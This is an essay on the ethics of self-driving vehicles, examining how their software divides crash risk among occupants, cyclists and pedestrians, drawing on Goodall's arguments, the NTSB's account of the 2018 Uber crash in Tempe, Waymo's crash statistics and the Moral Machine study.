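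These small risks add up because a company makes the decision for every car that runs its software. Sixty deaths in a billion passes is about one death in 17 million passes, and a human driver could pass cyclists all her life without hurting one. But if a company's cars made 2 billion such passes a year, the lane-centre rule would kill about 120 cyclists, and moving out by half a metre would kill about 60. As Goodall points out, once engineers encode such distances in software, any imbalance in the risk will show up as actual crashes.

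### The price of waiting

Waiting behind the cyclist has the lowest total and the lowest maximum, so the engineers who care about either would always wait if safety were all that mattered. Only the occupants-first engineer has a safety reason not to wait, because another car might hit the waiting one from behind, which raises the occupants' figure from 2 to 4.

A car that always waited might follow a cyclist for miles. Its designers therefore have to decide how much delay is worth how much safety, which in the simplified cost function is the job of the weight on delay. Governments already make this trade when they choose which roads to improve. Goodall's 2016 paper gives two values that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015, namely $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for saving one person an hour of travel. Compared with the pass at half a metre, waiting prevents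 46 − 9 = 37 deaths per billion, which is worth

37 × $9,400,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ $0.35 each time.

At $13.30 an hour, 35 cents pays for about 94 seconds. A car with one person in it and nobody behind should therefore be willing to wait for about a minute and a half. If there are four more cars behind, each with one person in it, the same money covers only about 19 seconds for each of them. (This treats the risk of waiting as the same however long it lasts, which is too generous for a long wait.)

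The calculation can also be run in reverse, from a waiting limit to the value of a life. Suppose an engineer never thinks about money and simply has the car overtake if the wait would be longer than 5 seconds. Five seconds of one person's time is worth a little under 2 cents. Accepting 37 extra deaths per billion overtakes to save 2 cents each time means valuing a life at about $500,000, roughly a twentieth of the official figure. The engineer never wrote that number down and might be appalled by it. People who object to putting any price on life face the same difficulty, because any limit on how long the car waits implies one.

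### Can a human take over?

The fifth of the nine criticisms Goodall answered is that at automation levels 2 and 3 a human can always take control, so the ethical decisions belong to the human. Goodall points out that the long-range radar of the time could detect objects only about 9 seconds ahead, so a car often could not give the driver the 7 to 14 seconds that highway designers allow for a reaction.

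Goodall's paper on the duty to act also describes a driving simulator study in which people riding in automated mode got seven seconds' warning of a stopped vehicle. They swerved and braked too hard, and failed to check their blind spots. In other studies it cites, people who had been blindfolded in an automated vehicle needed five or six seconds after the blindfold came off to understand the scene, and up to a minute to drive as well as people who had been watching all along. No program can predict with certainty what a pedestrian or a deer will do six seconds ahead, so the vehicle often has to act before the person inside is ready.

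Earlier warnings would not solve the problem, because many would be false. In a "flying pass", a driver approaches a stopped queue at high speed and swings into a turning lane at the last moment. Goodall notes that researchers who had fitted cars with sensors often needed video of the driver's face to distinguish this safe manoeuvre from a near-crash. If an alarm sounded every time, the car's occupant would soon learn to ignore it.

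This evidence is old. The simulator study dates from 2013, and Goodall took the blindfold result from a consumer magazine. But whatever the reaction times, the criticism concerns only emergencies. By the time a human takes the wheel, the software has already chosen the speed and position from which the emergency began. Someone supervising the car could also correct how much room it gives each cyclist, but then she would be doing much of the driving herself. At level 4, nobody needs to be watching.

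Even so, the fourth step of the argument is too strong, because an attentive human can sometimes decide in time. One well-known crash shows both that this is possible and why a company should not rely on it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

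The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary or travelling along the next lane. Its designers had also not programmed it to consider that a person might cross the road away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from her movement only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

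With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that she was in the car's path. Avoiding her would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 0.71 g, although the local police estimated that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road. The software then delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to step in, but it did not alert the operator. After that second, the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. Its design ruled out hard braking that would only make a crash less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

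Uber said it used the one-second delay because it feared false alarms, which might have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That fear is reasonable, since sudden braking may injure the car's occupants or cause the driver behind to hit it. The NTSB accepts that such a delay may make sense technically. But the delay also divides risk between people, because it spares those inside and behind the car some needless braking but makes the car respond a second later to real danger for anyone in front of it.

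The rule against braking just to soften a crash is harder to justify. If the car had braked at 0.71 g from the moment the software recognised the danger, it would have hit the woman at roughly 18 mph instead of 39. This simple calculation from the recorded speeds overstates the benefit, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber had limited how quickly they could do so. Still, a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact.

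Other decisions had removed further protection. Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the experimental software was driving, because the two sets of radar might have interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system working, varying the woman's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 out of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

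The one remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and decide how to respond, and could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB also faulted Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Research consistently finds that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and get worse as the machine gets better. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom looked at the recordings. A company that relies on human supervisors has to decide how many to employ and how closely to check on them, and other road users bear the risk if it decides badly. So designers still make an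 ethical choice when they rely on a human to take over, because the arrangements for supervision are part of the design.

The NTSB treats all this as a matter of safety management and does not discuss moral philosophy. A sceptic could reasonably say that Uber needed better engineers and managers, not ethicists, and for some of the faults that is true. When the software lost the record of where the woman had been, nobody benefited, so that was simply a defect. The delay before braking and the smaller crew are different, because each benefited some people while putting others in more danger.

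Uber's treatment of jaywalkers falls somewhere in between. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators to look out for people crossing in the middle of the road, and operators said they routinely met such people. Some people at Uber therefore knew about a group of pedestrians for whom the software made too little allowance. The woman was breaking Arizona law by crossing there, and the NTSB thought drugs might have impaired her judgement, but few people would conclude that a car may ignore the possibility of someone like her.

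### Do human drivers make ethical decisions?

The sixth criticism Goodall answers is that human drivers rarely make ethical decisions, even in a crash, and that it would be unfair to expect more of a machine. He replies that drivers make such decisions often without noticing, such as when they speed or cross a yellow line to give a cyclist more room. In his 2016 paper, he adds the example of a driver who swerves to avoid a jaywalker, putting herself in slight danger for someone to whom she owes no legal duty. Her reaction may be pure instinct, but he argues that in an automated vehicle, software written years earlier will replace instinct.

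Calling an instinctive swerve an ethical decision is a stretch. Most people would say that the driver had no time to decide anything, and would forgive her for swerving the wrong way for that reason. But this weakens the objection to machine ethics, because the excuse does not extend to software. An engineer who sets the distance at which a car passes cyclists can take a week over it, consult crash statistics and talk to cyclists, so it is fair to expect more of her than of a driver with half a second to react.

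Americans drove about 4.8 trillion kilometres a year when Goodall was writing. If a driver met a morally difficult situation only once in 100 million kilometres, far more than anyone drives in a lifetime, the United States would still have 48,000 such situations a year. A company with cars all over the country should therefore expect to face them regularly, even though individual drivers can be right that they never have.

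### Three ways to respond

In the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Fossa thinks that automating a whole job also hands the job's moral side to the machine. Society can therefore forbid self-driving vehicles, allow them but ignore the moral side of driving, or, as he prefers, have engineers build vehicles that are sensitive to moral considerations.

The unavoidability argument is mainly a reason against the second option. A car will still divide risk even if its designers refuse to think about how it does so. Fossa concedes that such a car need not be unsafe, because moral constraints are different from safety constraints. The cyclist example supports him. Of the three passes, moving out by half a metre causes the fewest deaths, so by that measure it is the safest. Yet it leaves the cyclist with almost four times the risk of the people in the car, although they are the ones who gain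 from overtaking. Someone could think this pass unfair without disputing its safety.

Fossa also considers machines that freeze whenever they meet a moral question. He objects that such machines would not really be autonomous and would have little appeal. For a car, stopping is also a manoeuvre in itself. It may be the best one available, as it is behind the cyclist, but on a fast road it endangers the people in the car and the drivers behind them.

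The argument covers only what follows if self-driving vehicles are on the road, so someone who prefers the first option, keeping them off it, can accept every step and still support a ban. After a ban, human drivers would go on dividing the risk as they do now. Fossa remarks only that it would be naive to expect moral considerations alone to settle whether people automate such tasks.

His third option, a "morally sensitive" car, could mean one that weighs competing values as it drives, or one whose designers thought about cyclists when they set its passing distance. Uber's changes after the crash were of the second kind, and none of them required the software to contain an ethical principle. The company kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on and went back to two people in each car. It also changed the software so that it kept track of an object's past positions, allowed for jaywalkers,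 and braked at once even if braking could only make a crash less severe. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the woman. The company also reported no increase in false alarms at its new top testing speed of 25 mph, so the old braking delay had done little to protect people, at least at low speeds.

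### Ethical effects and ethical reasoning

People can call a choice ethical because of how it affects others, or because whoever made it weighed right and wrong. The first three steps of the unavoidability argument concern only effects. They show that a car's passing distance matters morally, as the timing of a traffic light does, but not that the car reasons about morality or that it should.

In Moor's terms, the argument proves that every self-driving vehicle is at least an ethical-impact agent, a machine whose operation helps or harms people. If its designers set the passing distance with the cyclist's safety in mind, the vehicle is also an implicit ethical agent. The argument gives them a good reason to do that, since the car will affect her anyway, but no reason to build an explicit ethical agent, with a principle such as fairness in its code.

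Goodall says that a vehicle may make its ethical choices through instructions programmed in advance, machine learning, or both. In the joint reply, Rosas describes programmed instructions for a care robot as rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". The programmer derives these rules from ethical principles that stay outside the robot. A car could similarly have the rule "if there is a cyclist ahead and an oncoming car will arrive within eight seconds, wait", and it would treat the cyclist well even though its code contained nothing about what she is owed.

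To argue from here for explicit agents, a defender of machine ethics needs another premise, such as that nobody can foresee enough situations to write rules for them all. Goodall gives this some support when he says that, with so much driving, new situations that call for ethics should keep appearing. But a cost function can also handle new situations, because it can use the same weights to score a path no engineer imagined, without any ethical principle. The scores may turn out badly in a strange case, and the unavoidability argument doesn't settle whether engineers should then write their principles into the planner.

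It is also misleading to say that a company chose to endanger cyclists if nobody there ever thought about them. It would be better to say that the company settled the matter by default. This does not excuse anyone, because people can be to blame for failing to consider something they should have. A landlord who never thought about fire exits cannot defend himself by saying that he made no decision about them. The unavoidability argument is most useful against this sort of defence, whether or not the car has any ethics in its code.

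### Does the argument prove too much?

If every machine that can hurt someone makes ethical choices, then toasters do too, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins's complaint about household appliances also seems to count against this argument.

A car with no ethics in its code still makes ethical choices partly because it divides risk among people in a way that most appliances do not. It repeatedly exposes strangers to danger for the benefit of its occupants, and it can often protect one stranger only by endangering another. A toaster is most likely to burn the person making toast, and better insulation makes it safer for everyone.

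Some simple equipment resembles the car in this respect. A gas boiler has a flue that carries its exhaust gases out of the house. The installer can place the flue to protect either the owner's bedroom or the neighbour's. His choice divides a risk between the two households, and the neighbour may reasonably object to it. The unavoidability argument does cover the boiler, but this isn't absurd, because people already expect rules about where a flue may go.

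The argument applies to boilers as well as cars, and it would be absurd to conclude that a boiler should reason about ethics. This is another sign that the argument cannot establish a need for moral reasoning in either of them. Anyone who thinks a car should reason about ethics but a boiler should not has to point to a difference between them, such as the variety of situations a car meets or how quickly it has to respond.

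The unavoidability argument is also easy to confuse with the claim that artificial moral agents are inevitable, but it makes no prediction about what people will build. If every government banned self-driving vehicles, that claim would look much less plausible, but any such vehicle that drove would still divide risk among the people around it. Someone should therefore consider how the vehicle affects other people on the road, and engineers could do that without building a machine that knows right from wrong.

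## Could self-driving vehicles be safe enough to make the question idle?

The unavoidability argument begins with the claim that driving always puts someone at risk. Three of the nine criticisms that Goodall answered in 2014 amount to denying or downplaying this risk: that automated vehicles will hardly ever crash, that they will never hit each other, and that their overall benefits outweigh any flaw in their ethics. Nobody could test these claims properly when Goodall wrote, but driverless taxis have since covered hundreds of millions of miles in American cities.

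### Crashes that nothing can prevent

Roboticists say that a vehicle is in an inevitable collision state if it will hit something whatever it does next. The state includes the vehicle's speed as well as its position. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, 5 metres in front of a car, on a street too narrow for the car to swerve. If the car reacts instantly and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, then

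stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × 7).

At 10 metres per second (36 km/h) the car needs 7.1 metres to stop, so it will hit her at about 20 km/h however good its software is. At 7 metres per second (25 km/h) it needs 3.5 metres and stops in time.

In principle, a robot can check every path it plans and reject any that leads into such a state. Goodall reports that Fraichard and Asama, who introduced the idea, admitted that this cannot guarantee safety on public roads, even with perfect sensors, because people and animals are unpredictable. A vehicle has to rely on a model of how others usually behave and avoid paths on which a crash is fairly likely. Someone has to decide what probability of a crash is acceptable. A car that slowed to 25 km/h beside every parked van would protect more children but delay everyone else, so setting its speed is the same sort of choice as deciding how long to wait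 behind a cyclist.

The first of Goodall's three scenarios is a vehicle with imperfect systems. Hardware fails, software has bugs, and a vehicle may misperceive its surroundings or reason badly about them. Even a vehicle that correctly recognises a pedestrian has to guess whether she will step into the road. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an empty driverless taxi run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, hit a nine-year-old who was crossing in a school zone in Santa Monica. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) reports that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV while parents were dropping children off, and that the taxi was moving slowly. Whether or not the taxi could have stopped once the child appeared, its designers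 had already settled how fast it would pass double-parked cars near a school.

Goodall's second scenario puts perfect vehicles among human drivers. He imagines one waiting at a traffic signal, surrounded by other cars, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Something similar happened in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, when a speeding car struck a Waymo stopped at an intersection and pushed it into a second Waymo in the next lane, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026). Waymo put the car's speed at more than 128 km/h, where the limit was 56, according to *SUV phóng nhanh qua ngã tư* from the Vietnamese news site Soha. At that speed a car covers 50 metres in 1.4 seconds, which leaves a stationary taxi in a queue almost no chance of escape.

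Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. Waymo says the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, but failed to avoid 18% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own product, so the true figures may be worse.

In the third scenario, only perfect vehicles are on the road. They could predict each other's movements and communicate by radio, but they would still encounter deer, pedestrians and cyclists. Goodall cited 256,000 American crashes with wildlife in 2000, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists. He also thought this scenario was a long way off, because replacing 90% of the American fleet would take 30 years even if every new vehicle sold there were fully automated.

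The claim that automated vehicles will never hit each other therefore doesn't help the critics. It covers only part of the traffic, and the Phoenix crash shows that a human driver can cause such a collision. A more careful critic might say that automated vehicles will never cause a crash with each other. That may turn out to be nearly true, but everyone outside an automated vehicle would still be exposed to the same choices about speed and distance.

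### How far must a car drive to prove itself?

In 2014 Goodall could also reply that nobody had shown automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers. The proof takes a great deal of driving, because crashes are rare. If human drivers crash r times per mile on average, and crashes happen independently of each other, a car no better than they are has a probability of

e^(−rd)

of driving d miles without a crash, by luck alone. To be confident at level C that the car is better, one needs this probability to be no higher than 1 − C. Setting the two equal and solving for d gives

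d = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r.

At 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, so the car has to drive 4.6 times the average distance between human crashes without crashing. According to American figures for 2009, vehicles crashed about once every 158,000 miles and had a fatal crash once every 65 million. The car would therefore have to drive about 725,000 miles without any crash and 300 million without a fatal one. Goodall's chapter gives these distances as 1.1 million and 482 million kilometres, though the first is closer to 1.2 million. A self-driving heavy truck would need 2.6 million crash-free miles, because professional drivers on freeways crash less often.

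Google's cars had covered 435,000 miles by April 2013, but their test drivers had taken over to prevent hazards, so those miles were little evidence of what the software could do alone. Goodall was right that the safety benefit was still speculative.

The formula applies only to a car that has never crashed. If the car has had one crash, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is e^(−rd) × (1 + rd), which falls to 1% when rd is about 6.6. One fatal crash raises the required distance from 300 million miles to about 430 million, even if another driver caused it. No large fleet can avoid being hit for that long, so researchers now mostly compare the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers.

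Deaths remain the hardest outcome to judge. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the death rate with human drivers at 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022. If each death counts as a separate crash, the formula requires about 340 million miles without a death. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in at least one fatal crash. The company says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes alone, so it reports them together with serious injuries.

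### The record by 2026

The evidence is much better for less severe crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, examined the reports that operators had filed with the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates, incidents that were not real crashes, and those that happened off public roads or with the automation off, which left 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of these involved Waymos with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% lower than for human drivers in the same places, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

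The gap varied by city. Waymo's overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

Researchers at Waymo have published comparisons of its vehicles with human drivers in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first, which covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks. A later one covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo now uses the same methods for figures it updates as its mileage grows. By June 2026 its vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death.

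These comparisons depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the districts where its taxis drive most, then raises it because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without the second adjustment, the benchmark would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, so underreporting cannot account for most of the difference. The benchmark also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the lower figure makes the company look far worse than it should.

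The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver is a harder standard, and perhaps the one a careful person has in mind when deciding whether to take a driverless taxi. Waymo uses this standard in its own collision tests, but it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. An insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re at least removed the effect of old cars by comparing Waymo with human drivers of the newest models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers.

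The main comparison also leaves out freeways, covers cities with little snow, and does not adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) notes analysts' objection that the taxis drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The record does not show how they would perform on an unmapped country road in a blizzard. The data also come from only one company. Cruise, Zoox and others reported crashes to the regulator but not their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

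Even if the figures are right, they don't make the first criticism true. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and at Waymo's rate about 2.1 million vehicles would be in injury crashes over that distance. This is a rough estimate, because Waymo's miles come from city streets. Someone who writes software for the whole fleet can't sensibly ignore a risk just because it is small enough for a passenger to ignore on one trip.

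A low crash rate also results partly from choices about risk. If a vehicle hits few cyclists because its designers made it wait behind them, its record shows that the designers had a choice and chose well.

### Does ethics research cost lives?

The criticism about overall benefits implies that more people will die if ethics research delays the vehicles. An early model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, supports the general point about delay. As Waymo describes it, RAND compared releasing vehicles only marginally safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release could prevent more harm. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, vehicles that would cut this by 10% are ready now, and vehicles that would cut it by 90% will be ready in ten years. If everyone could switch at once, releasing the first kind now would save 4,000 people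 a year, or 40,000 before the better vehicles arrive.

The calculation changes if the early vehicles damage confidence in the later ones. The better vehicles would save 32,000 more people a year than the early ones, so a scandal that delayed them by more than 15 months would cancel the whole gain. Goodall made a similar point without numbers, arguing that people do not judge risks only by counting deaths (they fear a nuclear meltdown more than traffic, for example) and that vehicles have to behave acceptably to earn the public's trust.

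The case against delay has since become stronger. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) that people expect machines to be flawless but accept deaths caused by human drivers, and that this double standard kills people by slowing adoption. He gives the example of a power cut that darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Some Waymo taxis blocked traffic when they stopped at the dark intersections to request remote help, which made the news although none of the taxis crashed. He notes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers.

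Regulators should not lightly take a self-driving fleet off the road to review its ethics, because the delay could lead to more injuries. In June, Waymo (2026) estimated that its fleet, then driving more than 4 million miles a week, prevented about 13 injury crashes a week and one crash with a serious or fatal injury every eight days. At those rates, if the fleet stopped for 30 days and human drivers covered the same miles, there would be about 56 more injury crashes, including about four with a serious or fatal injury.

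But the criticism was about research, and research doesn't normally take vehicles off the road. A company can study how much room its cars should give cyclists while the cars are running, and update the software when it has an answer. To show that ethics research causes deaths, a critic would have to identify a release that the research delayed. Slotkin blames public distrust instead. He says that strong safety data have not increased trust, which fits Goodall's view that people care about more than the number of crashes but doesn't prove that ethics research would gain their trust.

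Another weakness of the appeal to overall benefit is that it only compares automated vehicles with human drivers. That comparison can help to decide whether to allow automated vehicles, but not which of two to build when both are safer than a human driver.

### Who is still hurt

Goodall reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's reply that fewer deaths overall may still mean more deaths in one group. Suppose crashes in a city kill 90 people in cars and 10 cyclists every year. Automated vehicles with one setting would reduce deaths in cars to 30 but raise cyclist deaths to 15. With another setting, 40 people in cars and 8 cyclists would die. The first setting has the lower total, 45 against 48, but 50% more cyclists would die than before so that people in cars could be safer. A cyclist could object to the first setting and still prefer automated vehicles with the second setting to human drivers.

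So far this has not happened with Waymo. The table compares the company's count of injury crashes up to June 2026 with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
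| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

Injury crashes in general fell by 82%, and injuries to cyclists and pedestrians fell at least as steeply. The counts are small and don't show whether some cyclists, such as children, benefited less than others. Even so, they make it very unlikely that Waymo's taxis endanger cyclists more than human drivers do in the same places.

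A group's share of crashes can rise while its risk falls, if other kinds of crash fall faster. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) looked at 322 crashes and found that the proportion involving non-motorised vehicles and objects had risen quickly, to more than 20% in 2023. That rise does not by itself confirm Lin's fear, because working out whether cyclists are in more danger requires the number of crashes per mile.

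Judging by airbag deployments, however, people inside the taxi have benefited more than those in other vehicles. Crashes in which an airbag went off in the Waymo itself were 95% less frequent than the human benchmark. Crashes in which only other vehicles' airbags went off, calculated by subtracting the first group from all airbag crashes, were only about 55% less frequent, at 0.24 per million miles compared with 0.55. This need not mean that Waymo favours its passengers, because nearly half of its injury crashes are rear-end crashes, in which the front airbags are more likely to go off in the car behind.

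Most of these crashes seem to be other drivers' mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often while it was waiting at a light or a stop sign. IIHS found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's taxis 40% less often than into human-driven cars, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which suggests that the taxis don't brake too readily. The taxis also hit the vehicle in front 91% less often.

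A crash in Tempe in September 2025 shows how protecting one person can put another at risk. An empty Waymo was turning right and had given way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Another car then struck and killed the motorcyclist, and its driver fled, as Boing Boing (2025) reported from the company's account and local news. Almost everyone would want the taxi to give way, but its designers still had to consider the people behind it when they decided how early and how hard it should brake.

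More driving could also offset some of the safety gain. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a self-driving taxi could drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. Waymo puts the threshold for a net increase in crashes at an 80% rise in total mileage, which is a miscalculation. But if a taxi's passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the trip replaces no car journey, and even a very safe taxi adds some danger for the cyclists it passes.

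Waymo's comparison with human drivers omits some harm. The company leaves out crashes that involved no contact with its vehicle, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. Understanding AI describes one such crash on a rainy morning in October 2025, after a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past, but an SUV that tried to go round it hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The comparison also excludes freeways, so this crash would not have counted even if the SUV had touched the Waymo.

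## Do crash dilemmas distract from the real ethical choices?

The second of the nine criticisms Goodall answered is that crashes involving hard moral choices will be extremely rare. Articles about the ethics of self-driving vehicles often begin with such a crash. In one example, a child runs into the road as a car approaches a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. Some engineers think nothing like this will ever happen. Some philosophers also want less discussion of these crashes, because they think the important ethical choices arise in ordinary driving.

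### How rare would they be?

David Twohig, a former manager at Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), an article on a French motoring site, reports his argument that a self-driving car could not, in theory, end up in a situation where it couldn't prevent an accident. As stated, this can't be right, because a speeding driver can hit even a stationary car, as happened in Phoenix. But Twohig could still be almost right about dilemmas, because the car in such a crash may have no way of protecting one person by harming another.

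The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) argues that human drivers are vanishingly unlikely to face a real trolley case. A driver would have to see the collision coming in time to consider alternatives, have just one other path, which also ends in a fatal collision, and still be able to steer into it. The article notes that such crashes never appear in the news or in court decisions. This is weak evidence because, as *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) points out, drivers who die cannot report that they had a choice, and survivors may not have realised they had one. Self-driving vehicles record much more about what happened before a crash, so investigators may eventually be able to count how often such dilemmas occur.

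Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so even very rare events happen regularly. If a true dilemma came up only once in 10 billion miles, self-driving cars covering all those miles would face about 320 a year. Waymo's fleet would face one only about every 48 years at the 4 million miles a week it was driving in June 2026.

But the numbers also support the critics' view. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) reports that 39,254 people died on American roads in 2024. If the right choice saved one more person in each of those 320 dilemmas, the lives saved would equal less than 1% of those deaths. A change to ordinary driving that prevented 5% of the deaths would save almost 2,000 people. Awad and colleagues say that society has to agree on how to resolve dilemmas however rare they are. A vehicle may well need some instruction for them, but the effort that instruction deserves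 depends on how often a vehicle will use it.

Goodall himself argues that morally ambiguous situations can arise wherever there is risk, however rare trolley cases are. He adds that the trolley problem is in one way easier than real driving, because it involves a single decision with known consequences. In his 2016 paper he imagines a car that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. The chance that someone runs out is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and the chance that another vehicle is in the blind spot is 2%. If the car would hit whatever was in its way, it should change lanes unless hitting the other vehicle would be more than about 30 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian. Someone has to decide how bad each collision would be, even though the car will probably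 hit nobody if it changes lanes.

In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons say it is unfair to reject all of machine ethics because people disagree about a few extreme dilemmas. They suspect that many critics do so because they assume every ethical dilemma is a matter of life and death. But the Andersons also hold that a machine should not operate by itself in a domain where it might face a question without an agreed answer. Applied strictly, this rule would keep self-driving vehicles off the road because of one unresolved dilemma, even if it came up only once in 10 billion miles. The rule ought to take rarity into account, since the vehicles could prevent many deaths in ordinary crashes in the meantime.

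### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 Awad and his co-authors launched a website, the Moral Machine, to find out how the public wants a car to resolve such dilemmas. Visitors saw a self-driving car that was about to kill one of two groups, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it.

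Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve covered six factors, with two dilemmas for each: sex, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of lives. In every dilemma the software also randomly varied which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate how much each factor influenced people's choices on average. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

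For each factor, the researchers calculated the difference between the probabilities that people would spare one kind of character and the other. For age the difference was 0.49, so people spared the younger group in about three-quarters of those choices. The table shows some of the results. The researchers also sorted 130 countries into three clusters, which they called Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and Southern (Latin America, France and some territories with French influence).

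| Preference | Strength worldwide | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | Strong | Weaker in the Southern cluster |
| More lives over fewer | Strong | Stronger in individualistic countries |
| Young over old | Strong | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Legal pedestrians over jaywalkers | Moderate | Stronger in richer countries with stronger legal institutions |
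| High status over low | Weaker | Stronger in countries with more economic inequality |
| Women over men | Weak | Stronger where women have better health and survival |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Weak | Similar in all three clusters |

Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion sometimes affected how strongly they held a preference, but never reversed one.

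These visitors had chosen to come to the site, so they may not represent their countries. Culturally similar countries gave similar answers, which suggests that the results are more than noise but does not show what people who never visited would have said. The site also gave no option to treat both groups alike. Someone who thought that a car should ignore social status still had to choose between an executive and a homeless person. If everyone had ignored status, though, these choices should have averaged out to no preference. Awad and colleagues admit that it was technologically unrealistic to tell people with complete certainty who each character was and who would die. They add that preferences may change once self-driving cars start killing real people in such dilemmas.

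### What would a majority prove?

The philosopher John Harris objected in 2020 that public agreement gives nobody the moral right to build such preferences into a car. Even if three-quarters of people would have a car kill an old man to spare a boy, that poll result would not entitle the car's makers to sacrifice him. The problem is obvious in the preference for sparing executives over homeless people.

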